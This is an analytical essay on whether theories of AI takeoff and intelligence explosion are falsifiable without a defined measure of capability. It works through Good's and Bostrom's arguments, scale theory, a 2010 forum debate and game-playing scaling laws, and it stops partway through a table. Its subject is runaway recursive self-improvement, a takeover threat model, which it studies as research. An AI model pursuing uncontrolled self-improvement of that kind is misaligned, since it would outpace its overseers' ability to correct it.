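# Must a falsifiable theory of AI takeoff say how capability is measured?

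## What does a theory of AI takeoff claim, and why does measurement matter to it?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. The term also refers to the speed of that change, and people disagree about whether it will be fast or slow. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react to each new development and engineers time to test systems of gradually increasing power. One lasting days would probably leave no time to add to the precautions in place at the start.

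Most theories of takeoff descend from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. His argument tacitly assumes that the step repeats, with each new machine designing a better one. Later writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and weak versions of it already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the loop, mentions AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and others that help write the code for their successors.

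Good's premises need only the word "better", which ranks machines without measuring the gaps between them. Suppose that successive machines score 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches 2. "Explosion" is a claim about how much better each machine is and how soon it arrives, and even a complete ranking doesn't provide that information.

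### Takeoff as a curve

Theorists draw a curve of capability against time, or write an equation that produces one. Capability means how well an AI system can do the tasks in question, though whether it is a quantity at all is disputed. Some theories instead plot capability against the resources developers use to increase it, namely computing power, research labour, money or time.

A common equation makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached. Write A for capability, *t* for time, and *k* and *p* for two constants:

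dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which capability rises. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress, and it determines the shape:

- With *p* = 0 there is no feedback. Capability rises by the same amount every year, which gives a straight line.
- With *p* between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential.
- With *p* = 1, capability rises by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth.
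- With *p* above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and the curve passes every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

To illustrate the last case, take *p* = 2, with A and *k* both equal to 1 at the start. Capability reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time and 100 after 0.99, and it grows without limit as time approaches 1. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, people who use such models generally think the model will stop matching reality before time 1, and claim only that it fits a substantial part of the growth before then better than an exponential would.

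Other claims concern sudden jumps in progress. The researcher Katja Grace counts a discontinuity when a single advance pushes some measure of progress well above what people would have expected from its past trend. She measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of rival usages, defines "continuous takeoff" as a path roughly in line with such an extrapolation. It also gives the industrial revolution as a difficult case. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an honest extrapolation made in 1800 would have been wrong, and whether the industrial revolution counts as a discontinuity depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster extrapolates from.

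The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter more generally in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, and to rise faster still after what he called the crossover, when the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady, and so thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, calls the equation "true by definition", which seems right, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides equal. Only the prediction that recalcitrance will not rise much could be wrong, and nobody can check that prediction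 without a number for intelligence.

A theory is falsifiable, in the sense that the philosopher Karl Popper made standard, if it rules out something that somebody could observe. "Capability will double every year" rules out much more than "capability will grow", provided that people can tell when capability has doubled.

A commenter in the same reading group asked what it would take to call one computer twice as smart as another. The smarter computer might compute twice as many square roots in the same time. It might also predict the weather a few days further ahead, and "smarter by a few days" seems a more natural description of that difference than "twice as smart".

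### Three kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone can measure human sensation, and failed to agree, mainly because its members meant different things by "measure". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measurement comes in several kinds. To tell which kind a scale belongs to, ask in what ways one could change all its numbers and still have it do its job. (He also had a fourth kind, in which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts. It has no bearing on growth.)

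An ordinal scale records only which of two things is greater, so changing the numbers loses no information as long as their order stays the same. Stevens's classic example was the hardness of minerals.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero. In Fahrenheit, the ratio between the same two temperatures is only 1.36.

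A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" stays true when the units change. Length is measured on such a scale, and so is temperature when it is counted from absolute zero. On that temperature scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise of about 3.5 per cent.

Exam marks are trickier, and closer to the case of AI. A mark is on a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, since 80 right answers are twice 40, but it is a much weaker measure of how much the student knows. If the examiner swaps thirty easy questions for thirty hard ones, the ranking of the class may stay the same while the gaps between students stretch in one place and shrink in another, even though the students haven't changed. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reprints a later version of Stevens's classification, accordingly puts raw scores in the ordinal row, next to mineral hardness. It lists standard scores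 (marks re-expressed as distances from the class average) as interval, but with a question mark.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales. If the same holds for AI capability, it poses a difficulty for theories of takeoff, because their claims about growth need more than a ranking. "Steady growth" means equal gains in equal times, which requires an interval scale. "Exponential growth" means equal percentage gains in equal times, which also requires a true zero.

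Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that statistical software had come to use Stevens's scheme as a guide, ignoring both the early criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal scores, which psychologists do all the time although his scheme doesn't strictly permit it, often leads to fruitful results. A forecaster could reasonably make the same defence for using the score available and seeing whether its trend holds. If it does, the forecaster has learned something about that score, but it doesn't follow that capability itself is growing steadily or exponentially.

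### What rescaling does to a graph

Rescaling means replacing each value on a scale with another while keeping their order. Suppose a laboratory releases one system a year, and each scores twice as high as the one before. The table gives these invented scores and two rescalings of them.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of score (base 2) | Square root of that logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
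| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 2.24 |

The scores curve sharply upward on a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal differences, but form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. So far, this is only a choice of how to plot them. If the scores were sums of money, growth would be exponential on either plot, because everyone agrees what a dollar is and a reader can recover the dollar amounts from the plot.

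Nobody has established which column holds the original numbers for capability. All three rank the six systems identically, but progress is exponential in the first column, steady in the second, and slower every year in the third. Someone who predicted exponential progress in capability could cite the first column, and a critic could cite either of the others, without disagreeing about what any of the systems did.

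Bostrom's recalcitrance also depends on how capability is measured. Suppose the laboratory puts in the same effort every year. Using the measure in the first column, its yearly gain doubles each year, so recalcitrance halves, much as in the argument for a fast takeoff. Recalcitrance is constant using the second column's measure and rises using the third's.

This puzzle also arises with real measurements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so some papers contrast chess with fields where progress is exponential. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points conventionally means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies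 its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Chess at least has an agreed contest with a winner and a loser, whereas there is no agreement on what to count for intelligence in general. The computer scientist François Chollet, for example, holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that a list of the skills it already has does not measure this.

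### Bostrom's three speeds

One way round the difficulty is to measure the time that takeoff takes, and leave the curve alone. Bostrom's best-known definitions do this. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Time is about as good a scale as anyone could want: Stevens pointed out that one period can properly be double another. (Even so, the clock has its critics. Tobias Baumann, a writer on AI risk, has suggested counting in "economic" or "political" time, which runs faster when the economy or society is changing faster.)

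It is hard to decide when a takeoff starts and ends. Bostrom measures from when a machine is roughly at human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, which he describes as "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Baumann objects that AI will probably pass people in some fields long before others, so no single moment is the arrival of human level. The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured length of the takeoff. For example, machines might match the best human mathematicians in 2030, match people in the last remaining field in 2048, and reach strong superintelligence (supposing that everyone could recognise it) in 2050. The takeoff would be slow if measured from 2030, since it would last twenty years, but moderate if measured from 2048, since it would last two.

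Other writers choose other endpoints. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes measuring from AI that triples the available research labour to AI that makes the top human scientists obsolete. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff by the growth of world output instead of capability. Kokotajlo, who checked Christiano's definition against economic history for the research group AI Impacts, set out Bostrom's three speeds and then remarked that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are "generally ambiguous".

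Still, defining takeoff by its duration requires less measurement than plotting a curve. It takes only two recognisable levels of capability and the dates they are reached, not equal units in between. This leaves open whether a theorist must choose a scale for capability before anyone can test the theory. On one view, a prediction about the growth of capability has no content until its author names the scale, since some rescaling can make almost any record fit. On another, a theory can make testable claims that come out the same on every reasonable scale, or that concern dates and events and mention no scale.

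## What can "the same gain for each doubling of resources" mean?

In 2010 an AI researcher posted an essay on an internet forum arguing that a runaway AI was unlikely. He had once believed in the danger, but changed his mind because he thought that, almost everywhere, each doubling of resources tends to bring the same increase in capability. He called this rule the curve of capability. Well into a discussion of more than 250 comments, one commenter noticed that the rule has two meanings, which lead to very different predictions about AI. The author chose one of them, but that did not settle the matter either.

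The forum used "foom" to mean a runaway in which an AI improves itself so quickly that the small group controlling it leaves the rest of the world behind. The author thinks this can't happen, because each step takes twice as much computing power as the one before. An AI that has become somewhat cleverer by doubling its computing power must double it again to become cleverer by the same amount.

### One rule, many measures

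In the late 1980s, the author added half a megabyte of memory to one of his computers, and some twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to another. The later upgrade was about four thousand times larger, but the two felt much the same to him. He attributed this to each having doubled the memory. He then found the same pattern in many other fields.

| Example | Resource | What he took as the gain |
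|---|---|---|
| Home computers | Memory | How much better the machine felt to use |
| Chess and Go programs | Computing power | Playing strength, in ratings or ranks |
| Chip design | Computing power spent on the design | Computing power of the next generation |
| Rockets | Energy and labour | A series of feats, from the first liquid-fuel rocket to the Moon landings |
| Bombs | Labour, industry and money | People killed |
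| Programs, essays and novels | Time spent writing | A "significant" difference in the result |
| Animal brains | Number of neurons | What the animal can do |

The rows in the right-hand column share no unit, and most have no unit at all, so nobody can check whether the step from the V2 missile to Sputnik was the same size as the step from Sputnik to Apollo.

Some of these measures also make an equal gain per doubling much more likely. One commenter pointed out that a sound carrying ten times the energy seems only a bit louder. A user's impression of a memory upgrade may work the same way, so that a four-thousandfold difference is barely noticeable. Chess ratings have a similar effect because they are logarithmic. Even skill at a single game can be measured in several ways. Another commenter listed four measures of the gap between two Go players: the odds that the better one wins, the logarithm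 of those odds, and the number of handicap stones or of bonus points needed to even up the game. The commenter didn't know which was right.

Nuclear bombs are the most awkward case. The author granted that nuclear explosives pack about a million times as much energy into a given weight as chemical ones, which looks like a very large jump. But he thought weapons should be judged by their effects, so he counted deaths. Estimates for Hiroshima run from 90,000 to 166,000, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed over 100,000, so by this measure nuclear weapons were comparable to earlier ones. Counting deaths per bomb would have shown a jump, but he dismissed that comparison because the first nuclear weapons took two billion dollars and the labour of 130,000 people to build. That's a fair point about cost, but it introduces another measure. A commenter doubted that a death toll was the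 right measure for weapons that had changed world politics, and someone replied that gunpowder had also changed it, but earlier.

Another reader suspected that the author had noticed two or three cases of diminishing returns and then looked for more. The author answered that he had deliberately picked fields known for fast progress, where his rule was most likely to fail. This is a sensible way to choose fields, but it doesn't help with the choice of measure within each field, which he made case by case, already knowing the field's history.

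### What the author said would prove him wrong

He wrote that if his theory were false, people should be able to get sustained faster-than-exponential improvement wherever they feed the output of an optimisation process back into the process itself. He suggested looking at programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb. If the theory were true, steady exponential improvement would remain the best anyone could get.

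This is a better prediction than many theories of takeoff offer, because it specifies where to look and what pattern to look for. However, the pattern requires a ratio scale. Chip designers can count transistors or calculations per second, but it is unclear what one should count for programming tools.

A dispute about algorithms showed how much room for interpretation this left. A commenter brought up RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers had challenged people to factor. Early estimates of the time required were enormous, even allowing for faster computers, but mathematicians found much better methods and it was factored far sooner than predicted. The author replied with a general version of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering. If a task makes up 5 per cent of a job, even an infinite speedup of that task improves the whole job by only about 5 per cent. He argued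 that every problem a new algorithm solves was a small part of some bigger problem.

His opponent objected that one can always invent a bigger problem after the fact, and that doing so is moving the goalposts. I think he was right, at least about the reply as it stood, because if the author may enlarge the job whenever part of it speeds up, no speedup counts against him. The author did name one algorithmic discovery that would refute the theory, a constructive proof that P = NP, which would give a general method for quickly solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, so a theory that only this discovery could refute would be very unlikely to be refuted.

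### Two readings of "the same"

The ambiguity emerged in a discussion of factories. Someone had compared the capability curve to the economic law of diminishing returns, but the author preferred a comparison with manufacturing. He remembered reading that each doubling of the total number of widgets a factory has made improves the process by a certain amount, and that this was remarkably consistent across industries. Another participant recalled the figure as 20 per cent.

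A commenter then objected that this was a different kind of curve from the one in the essay. "The same amount" could mean the same number of units or the same percentage:

- On the additive reading, each doubling of resources adds the same number of units of capability. Capability forms a straight line when only resources are on a logarithmic axis. A simple formula is C = 1 + log₂ R, where C is capability and R is resources.
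- On the proportional reading, each doubling of resources multiplies capability by the same factor. Capability forms a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic axes (a log-log graph). The formula is C = R^a, where *a* is the slope of the line.

| Resources | Additive | Proportional, a = 0.5 | Proportional, a = 1 | Proportional, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
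| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Every column fits the rule as the essay stated it. Each doubling of resources adds one unit of capability in the additive column, and 41, 100 and 183 per cent in the three proportional columns. When resources reach 1,024, capability would be 11 on the additive reading, and 32, 1,024 or 32,768 on the proportional reading, depending on the slope.

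The author replied that he meant a straight line on a log-log graph. His clearest example was chip design, where doublings of input give doublings of output. He added that he was arguing against growth faster than that, such as each doubling taking half the time of the one before.

This clarification is hard to reconcile with much of the essay. The claim that brains need exponentially more neurons for each further increase in capability is most naturally read as additive, and so is the claim about chess ratings. The author's tentative explanation of the rule was also additive. He suggested that finding a solution is exponentially hard when all one can do is test candidates. Suppose that every extra step in a puzzle doubles the number of candidates. Then doubling the computing power lets the solver handle puzzles one step longer, whether they had ten steps before or a hundred, so the gain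 is a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed percentage.

A third participant pointed out that, given this clarification, a capability curve that bent upwards on a log-log graph would refute the theory even if it had no sudden jump. Several times elsewhere in the discussion, the author had defended himself by arguing that progress would be continuous. He had said, for instance, that understanding intelligence comes in degrees, and that the first prototype of a new technology is rarely much more useful than what it replaces. Those arguments could all be right without supporting his theory, since a continuous curve can still bend sharply upwards.

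### Adding feedback

Both readings relate capability to resources, not to time, so predicting next year's capability also requires knowing how fast resources grow. Suppose investors double resources every two years regardless of what AI does. Capability then grows linearly over time on the additive reading and exponentially on the proportional reading. The slope changes the rate of exponential growth, but even a slope of 1.5 doesn't make growth faster than exponential.

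A runaway needs feedback of the kind Good described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had long argued that a fast takeoff was likely, complained in the comments that the author had entirely ignored this feedback. He added that an AI might find large amounts of fast hardware already available, or build new infrastructure quickly. The author replied that feedback already exists, since each generation of computers helps to design the next, and that it has produced steady exponential growth.

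Yudkowsky later made this the central issue of his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets by using the work of existing minds, together with computing power, to make new ones. A small model can show that the two readings give very different answers.

Assume that capability sets the rate at which resources grow, so that a system twice as capable adds computing power, or the money to buy it, twice as fast:

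dR/dt = C

Resources start at 1, and time is measured in units that make the constant in the equation equal to 1. The assumption gives capability the unit it lacked, because "twice as capable" now means "adds resources twice as fast".

The additive reading gives dR/dt = 1 + log₂ R. The logarithm rises very slowly as resources increase, so resources grow only a little faster than linearly. They reach about 49 at time 10 and about 905 at time 100, which is eighteen times as much after ten times as long. Capability rises from 6.6 to 10.8 over the same period.

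Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) derives the same kind of curve in a series of posts on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T × log T, only slightly faster than linearly. CITP considers it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. But "intelligence" in that equation plays the role of resources in the model above. The same mathematics therefore describes either intelligence growing slightly faster than linearly or capability flattening out, depending on which of the two quantities is used as the measure of capability.

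On the **proportional reading**, dR/dt = R^a. This is the growth equation from the previous section, with resources in place of capability and the slope *a* in place of the exponent *p*.

With *a* = 0.5, the square root of R starts at 1 and rises at a constant rate of one half per unit of time, so R = (1 + t/2)². Capability in this case is the square root of resources, so it rises in a straight line.

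With *a* = 1, growth is exponential, and R = e^t.

With *a* = 1.5, the quantity 1/√R starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time, so R = (1 − t/2)⁻². At time 2, 1/√R reaches zero and resources become infinite.

| Time | Additive | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
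| 10 | 49 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

The additive and exponential columns are nearly identical up to time 1, where they differ by about 1 per cent. An observer with records from only that period could not tell which kind of growth was happening, though by time 10 one column is about 450 times the other.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover this whole range, including cases where the intelligence of successive systems explodes, cases where self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. So knowing that AI is helping to build better AI is not enough to tell us which outcome to expect.

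The result depends as much on the assumption about feedback as on the reading. If capability instead sets the percentage rate at which resources grow, as an investor's skill might set the rate of return, then dR/dt = C × R. Even the additive reading now gives faster-than-exponential growth, with resources at about 9 by time 1 and about 123,000 by time 2, but they never become infinite in finite time. Under the proportional reading, they do so for every slope above zero. The essay contained no equation for feedback, so a reader can't tell which version the author would have accepted.

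### The missing slope

The author clarified that capability plotted against resources is a straight line on a log-log graph. That is true of all three proportional columns, including the one that ends in infinity under the simpler assumption, dR/dt = C, which is the more favourable one for him. We therefore can't use the clarified rule to predict or rule out runaway growth until someone states the slope.

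In the model, each doubling of resources takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the one before. With *a* = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last, and with *a* = 1, they all take the same time. With *a* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. He offered his rule to refute this pattern, which was his own example of what could not happen, but the line on the log-log graph is still straight.

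The chip example does imply a slope. If doubling the input doubles the output, then *a* = 1, and feedback produces the steady exponential growth he described. The most charitable interpretation of his theory is therefore that *a* never exceeds 1. That would be a substantial claim, and it would rule out a runaway under the simpler assumption about feedback.

It would also put his best example on the boundary. In the model, any slope *a* above 1 leads to a singularity at time 1/(*a* − 1), which is time 10 for a slope of 1.1 and time 100 for a slope of 1.01. Someone who measured the slope as 1 ± 0.1 could not tell whether growth would slow down, stay exponential or reach a singularity. The slope also varies from case to case. If a doubling of production cuts a factory's costs by 20 per cent, as the participant in the thread remembered, then output per dollar rises by a quarter, and *a* is only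 about 0.32.

Another dispute was over what the history of chips can show about AI. Several commenters argued that people still did an essential part of the design work, and that a process can't go faster than its slowest step. If human thought takes up half the time needed to design a chip, even infinitely fast computers can only halve the total. The steady growth of the past might then reflect the steady pace of human engineers, and would be weak evidence about a loop without them. But a programmer who worked on chip-design software reported that its running time was a major bottleneck, which suggests that the machine's share of the loop was already large. The author added that some bottleneck would always remain, if only the need to collect data from the real world. He may be right, but progress could still be as fast as that bottleneck allows.

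### Breaks in the line

The author admitted one exception to his rule. Over the past five or six million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size, which is about one and a half doublings, and the result was language, abstract thought and mastery of the planet. He explained this by saying that the chimpanzee (his stand-in for those ancestors) had superb perception and movement but almost no ability to handle symbols. Evolution only had to add that ability, because everything else was already in place. He thought this couldn't happen with AI, because researchers had been working on every promising approach and so had left no comparable ability missing.

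Yudkowsky replied that nothing but the author's assertion supported the idea that there was only one such jump. In his view, chimpanzees were complete animals, well suited to their surroundings, rather than lopsided ones, and a further change could still make an enormous difference. People might look just as complete to themselves. This is a strong point, because the author could call chimpanzees "lopsided" only after he knew what they had been missing.

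Another commenter thought the list of exceptions was too short because it omitted agriculture, industrialisation and computerisation, which the commenter considered sudden changes. The commenter also said the author had wrongly inferred from diminishing returns within a certain range that no abrupt change would occur outside it. This objection applies to the proportional reading even if the slope is measured very carefully, since the slope may hold only for the methods in use at the time.

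The essay's account of Go includes such a change. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them got no benefit from a faster computer. After programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, each doubling of computing power brought a roughly constant improvement in rank. Anyone who extrapolated the earlier flat trend would have predicted that more computing power was useless for Go, just before it became one of the main ways to make a program stronger.

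## Which claims about growth survive a change of scale?

Go programmers found that each doubling of computing power raised a program's rank by a roughly constant amount. In games, one can convert such a finding exactly to another scale, because every rating implies a prediction about who will win.

Elo ratings, as the first section explained, are logarithms of playing strength, with 400 points for every tenfold difference in the odds. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points whenever its computing power doubles. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent (counting a draw as half a win), or odds of 1.78 to 1, so each doubling of computing power multiplies the program's strength by 1.78. In the proportional reading, strength = R^a, the slope *a* is then 0.83. A lead of 120.4 points means odds of 2 to 1, so a program that gained 120.4 points per doubling would also double its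 strength, and its slope would be 1.

Here the additive and proportional readings are two descriptions of the same matches, although the participants in the 2010 exchange treated them as rival theories. With each doubling, the rating rises by a constant amount and strength rises by a constant percentage.

Princeton CITP calls Elo "the natural measure" of chess skill. It cites the straight-line rise in ratings over thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially, as an example of diminishing returns. One merit of Elo is that a 100-point lead means the same expected result anywhere on the scale. Strength has an equivalent merit, since a player twice as strong as another has odds of 2 to 1 anywhere on the scale.

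### What computing power buys in games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength changes with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. He varied the size of the models, the length of training and the size of the board, and saved 2,800 snapshots, which played about 700 million matches. The best rating available for a given amount of compute followed the same pattern on every board. As compute increased, the rating stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play.

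Jones also offered a simpler version, that an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that winning two thirds of the time with twice the compute corresponds to a slope of 1, whereas Jones's data give about 1.3. The two-thirds figure interested Jones because a much simpler contest produces it. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones suggested that Hex might work similarly, with each agent choosing from a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though he allowed that the match might be a coincidence. If he is right, strength corresponds to the number of strategies in the pool, a concrete meaning that a rating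 lacks.

Neumann and Gros ran their own experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, both games about making lines. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, and found a slope of 0.55 for compute in both games. They say other researchers sometimes overlooked such power laws because these laws appear on the Elo scale as a steady gain per doubling. They could not explain why Hex gave a steeper slope. The cause may be the game itself, or Jones's choice to make his networks deeper as well as wider.

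*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses historical records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. In the table, the slope is the number of points per tenfold increase, divided by 400.

| Work | Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Slope *a* for strength | Strength multiplied, per doubling, by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
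| Jones | Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess | 242 | 0.605 | 1.52 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go | 246 | 0.615 | 1.53 |

The last two rows mix the effects of hardware and software, because programmers improved their methods over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994.

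In the previous section's simpler model, a slope of 1 separated a slowdown from a runaway. The slope for Hex is above 1, but that would matter only if the odds of winning determined the speed of further progress. Nobody has shown that a program with ten times the odds of winning at Hex is ten times faster at designing Hex programs.

### Does exponential compute buy only linear gains?

Thompson and colleagues drew a gloomier lesson from chess, Go and three other fields. They wrote that linear improvement in these fields takes exponentially more computing power, whereas economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs. A tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It raises the accuracy score of protein-folding predictions by 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, though that estimate rests on only five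 systems. It also raises the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for drilling getting harder every year.

Chess and Go seem to depart from a power law only because of the choice of scale, since strength does follow one. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the raw ratings and got a slope of only 0.05, so each doubling of computing power raises a rating by about 3.5 per cent. But a percentage of a rating has no meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to every rating, a rise from 2,000 to 2,070 would become a rise from 3,000 to 3,070, which is 2.3 per cent, and no prediction about any match would change. Jones set perfect play at zero, so most of his agents have negative ratings. Thompson and colleagues compare their slopes with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect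 of physical capital on national output, and conclude that an extra unit of ordinary capital does far more than an extra unit of computing power. If they had used strength instead of ratings, the slope for chess would be 0.6, which is higher than the estimates for capital.

The weather result is more secure because temperature errors have a true zero, but rescaling affects it too. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in computing power cut the error from 4 degrees to 3⅔, 3⅓ and 3. Precision, measured as one divided by the error, would then rise by 9, 10 and 11 per cent, so exponential growth in computing power would produce faster-than-exponential growth in precision.

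Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gave these findings as one of five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He wrote that exponential growth in computer capacities has led "at best to linear growth in performance". If intelligence follows the same rule, even exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. He invited anyone who dislikes these measures to supply others that rise exponentially, and said nobody had yet offered a plausible one.

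Playing strength is such a measure for two of the five fields, and it comes from the same matches. Thorstad has a good reply available in an argument he made about transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He argued that anyone who concludes that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent must say in what sense, and must then explain why intelligence in that sense would proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent machines. Playing strength fails the same test. The chess program Stockfish is rated 665 points above the best rating any human player has achieved, which makes it about 46 times as strong, but nobody would infer that it is 46 times as good at writing chess programs.

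Elo also fails this test. If rating points do not measure the ability to design machines, a linear rise in Elo is no reason to expect that ability to rise linearly.

Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Approvals can be counted, so rescaling cannot remove this decline, though one could ask whether the later drugs did more good.

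His second example depends more on the scale. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if a given percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip always counts as the same amount of output. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over the period. If productivity is instead measured as transistors added per unit of research, it increased more than a hundred-thousand-fold.

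The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related complaint about language models in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Ord thinks the graphs that encouraged AI companies show extremely poor returns. In these graphs, test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls steadily as compute increases. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute.

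Test loss is itself logarithmic, though. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model typically gives the right continuation a chance of 1 in 16. Halving its loss raises that to 1 in 4, and halving it again raises it to 1 in 2. Each halving takes the same millionfold increase in compute, but the first quadruples the chance and the second only doubles it. Modest gains on any of these scales could also matter a great deal if there are thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a query costing $100,000 could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

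Part of the argument doesn't need a scale for capability. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord stressed in February 2026 that the steady gains come from exponential increases in inputs, which can't go on for ever. Chess programs' computing power grew by about 38 per cent a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. At 19 per cent a year, it would take about thirteen. If computing power were all that mattered, at the slower rate programs would take nearly twice as long to get from any level of play to any higher one, whatever numbers people gave those levels.

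### How to straighten any curve

Elo and strength are only two of the scales on which one could rate chess players. Once every rescaling is allowed, the shape of a single rising curve stops meaning anything. Take any theory of the form dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress depends on the level already reached and is always above zero. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Now give each level a new score, B, by adding up all the times needed to climb to it:

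B = ∫ dA/f(A)

Suppose capability follows a smooth rising curve f over time, and let B label each level of capability with the time at which AI reaches it. B then rises by one unit per unit of time, so its path is a straight line whatever the shape of f. A second rescaling can turn that line into any other smooth rising curve. The claim "capability will grow exponentially", made about a single curve without naming a scale, therefore rules out only stagnation and decline.

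Suppose a machine's success rate at some kind of task rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent over a year. An engineer might prefer to count the average number of tasks the machine attempts per failure.

| Time in years | Success rate | Tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.875 | 87.5% | 8 | 3 |
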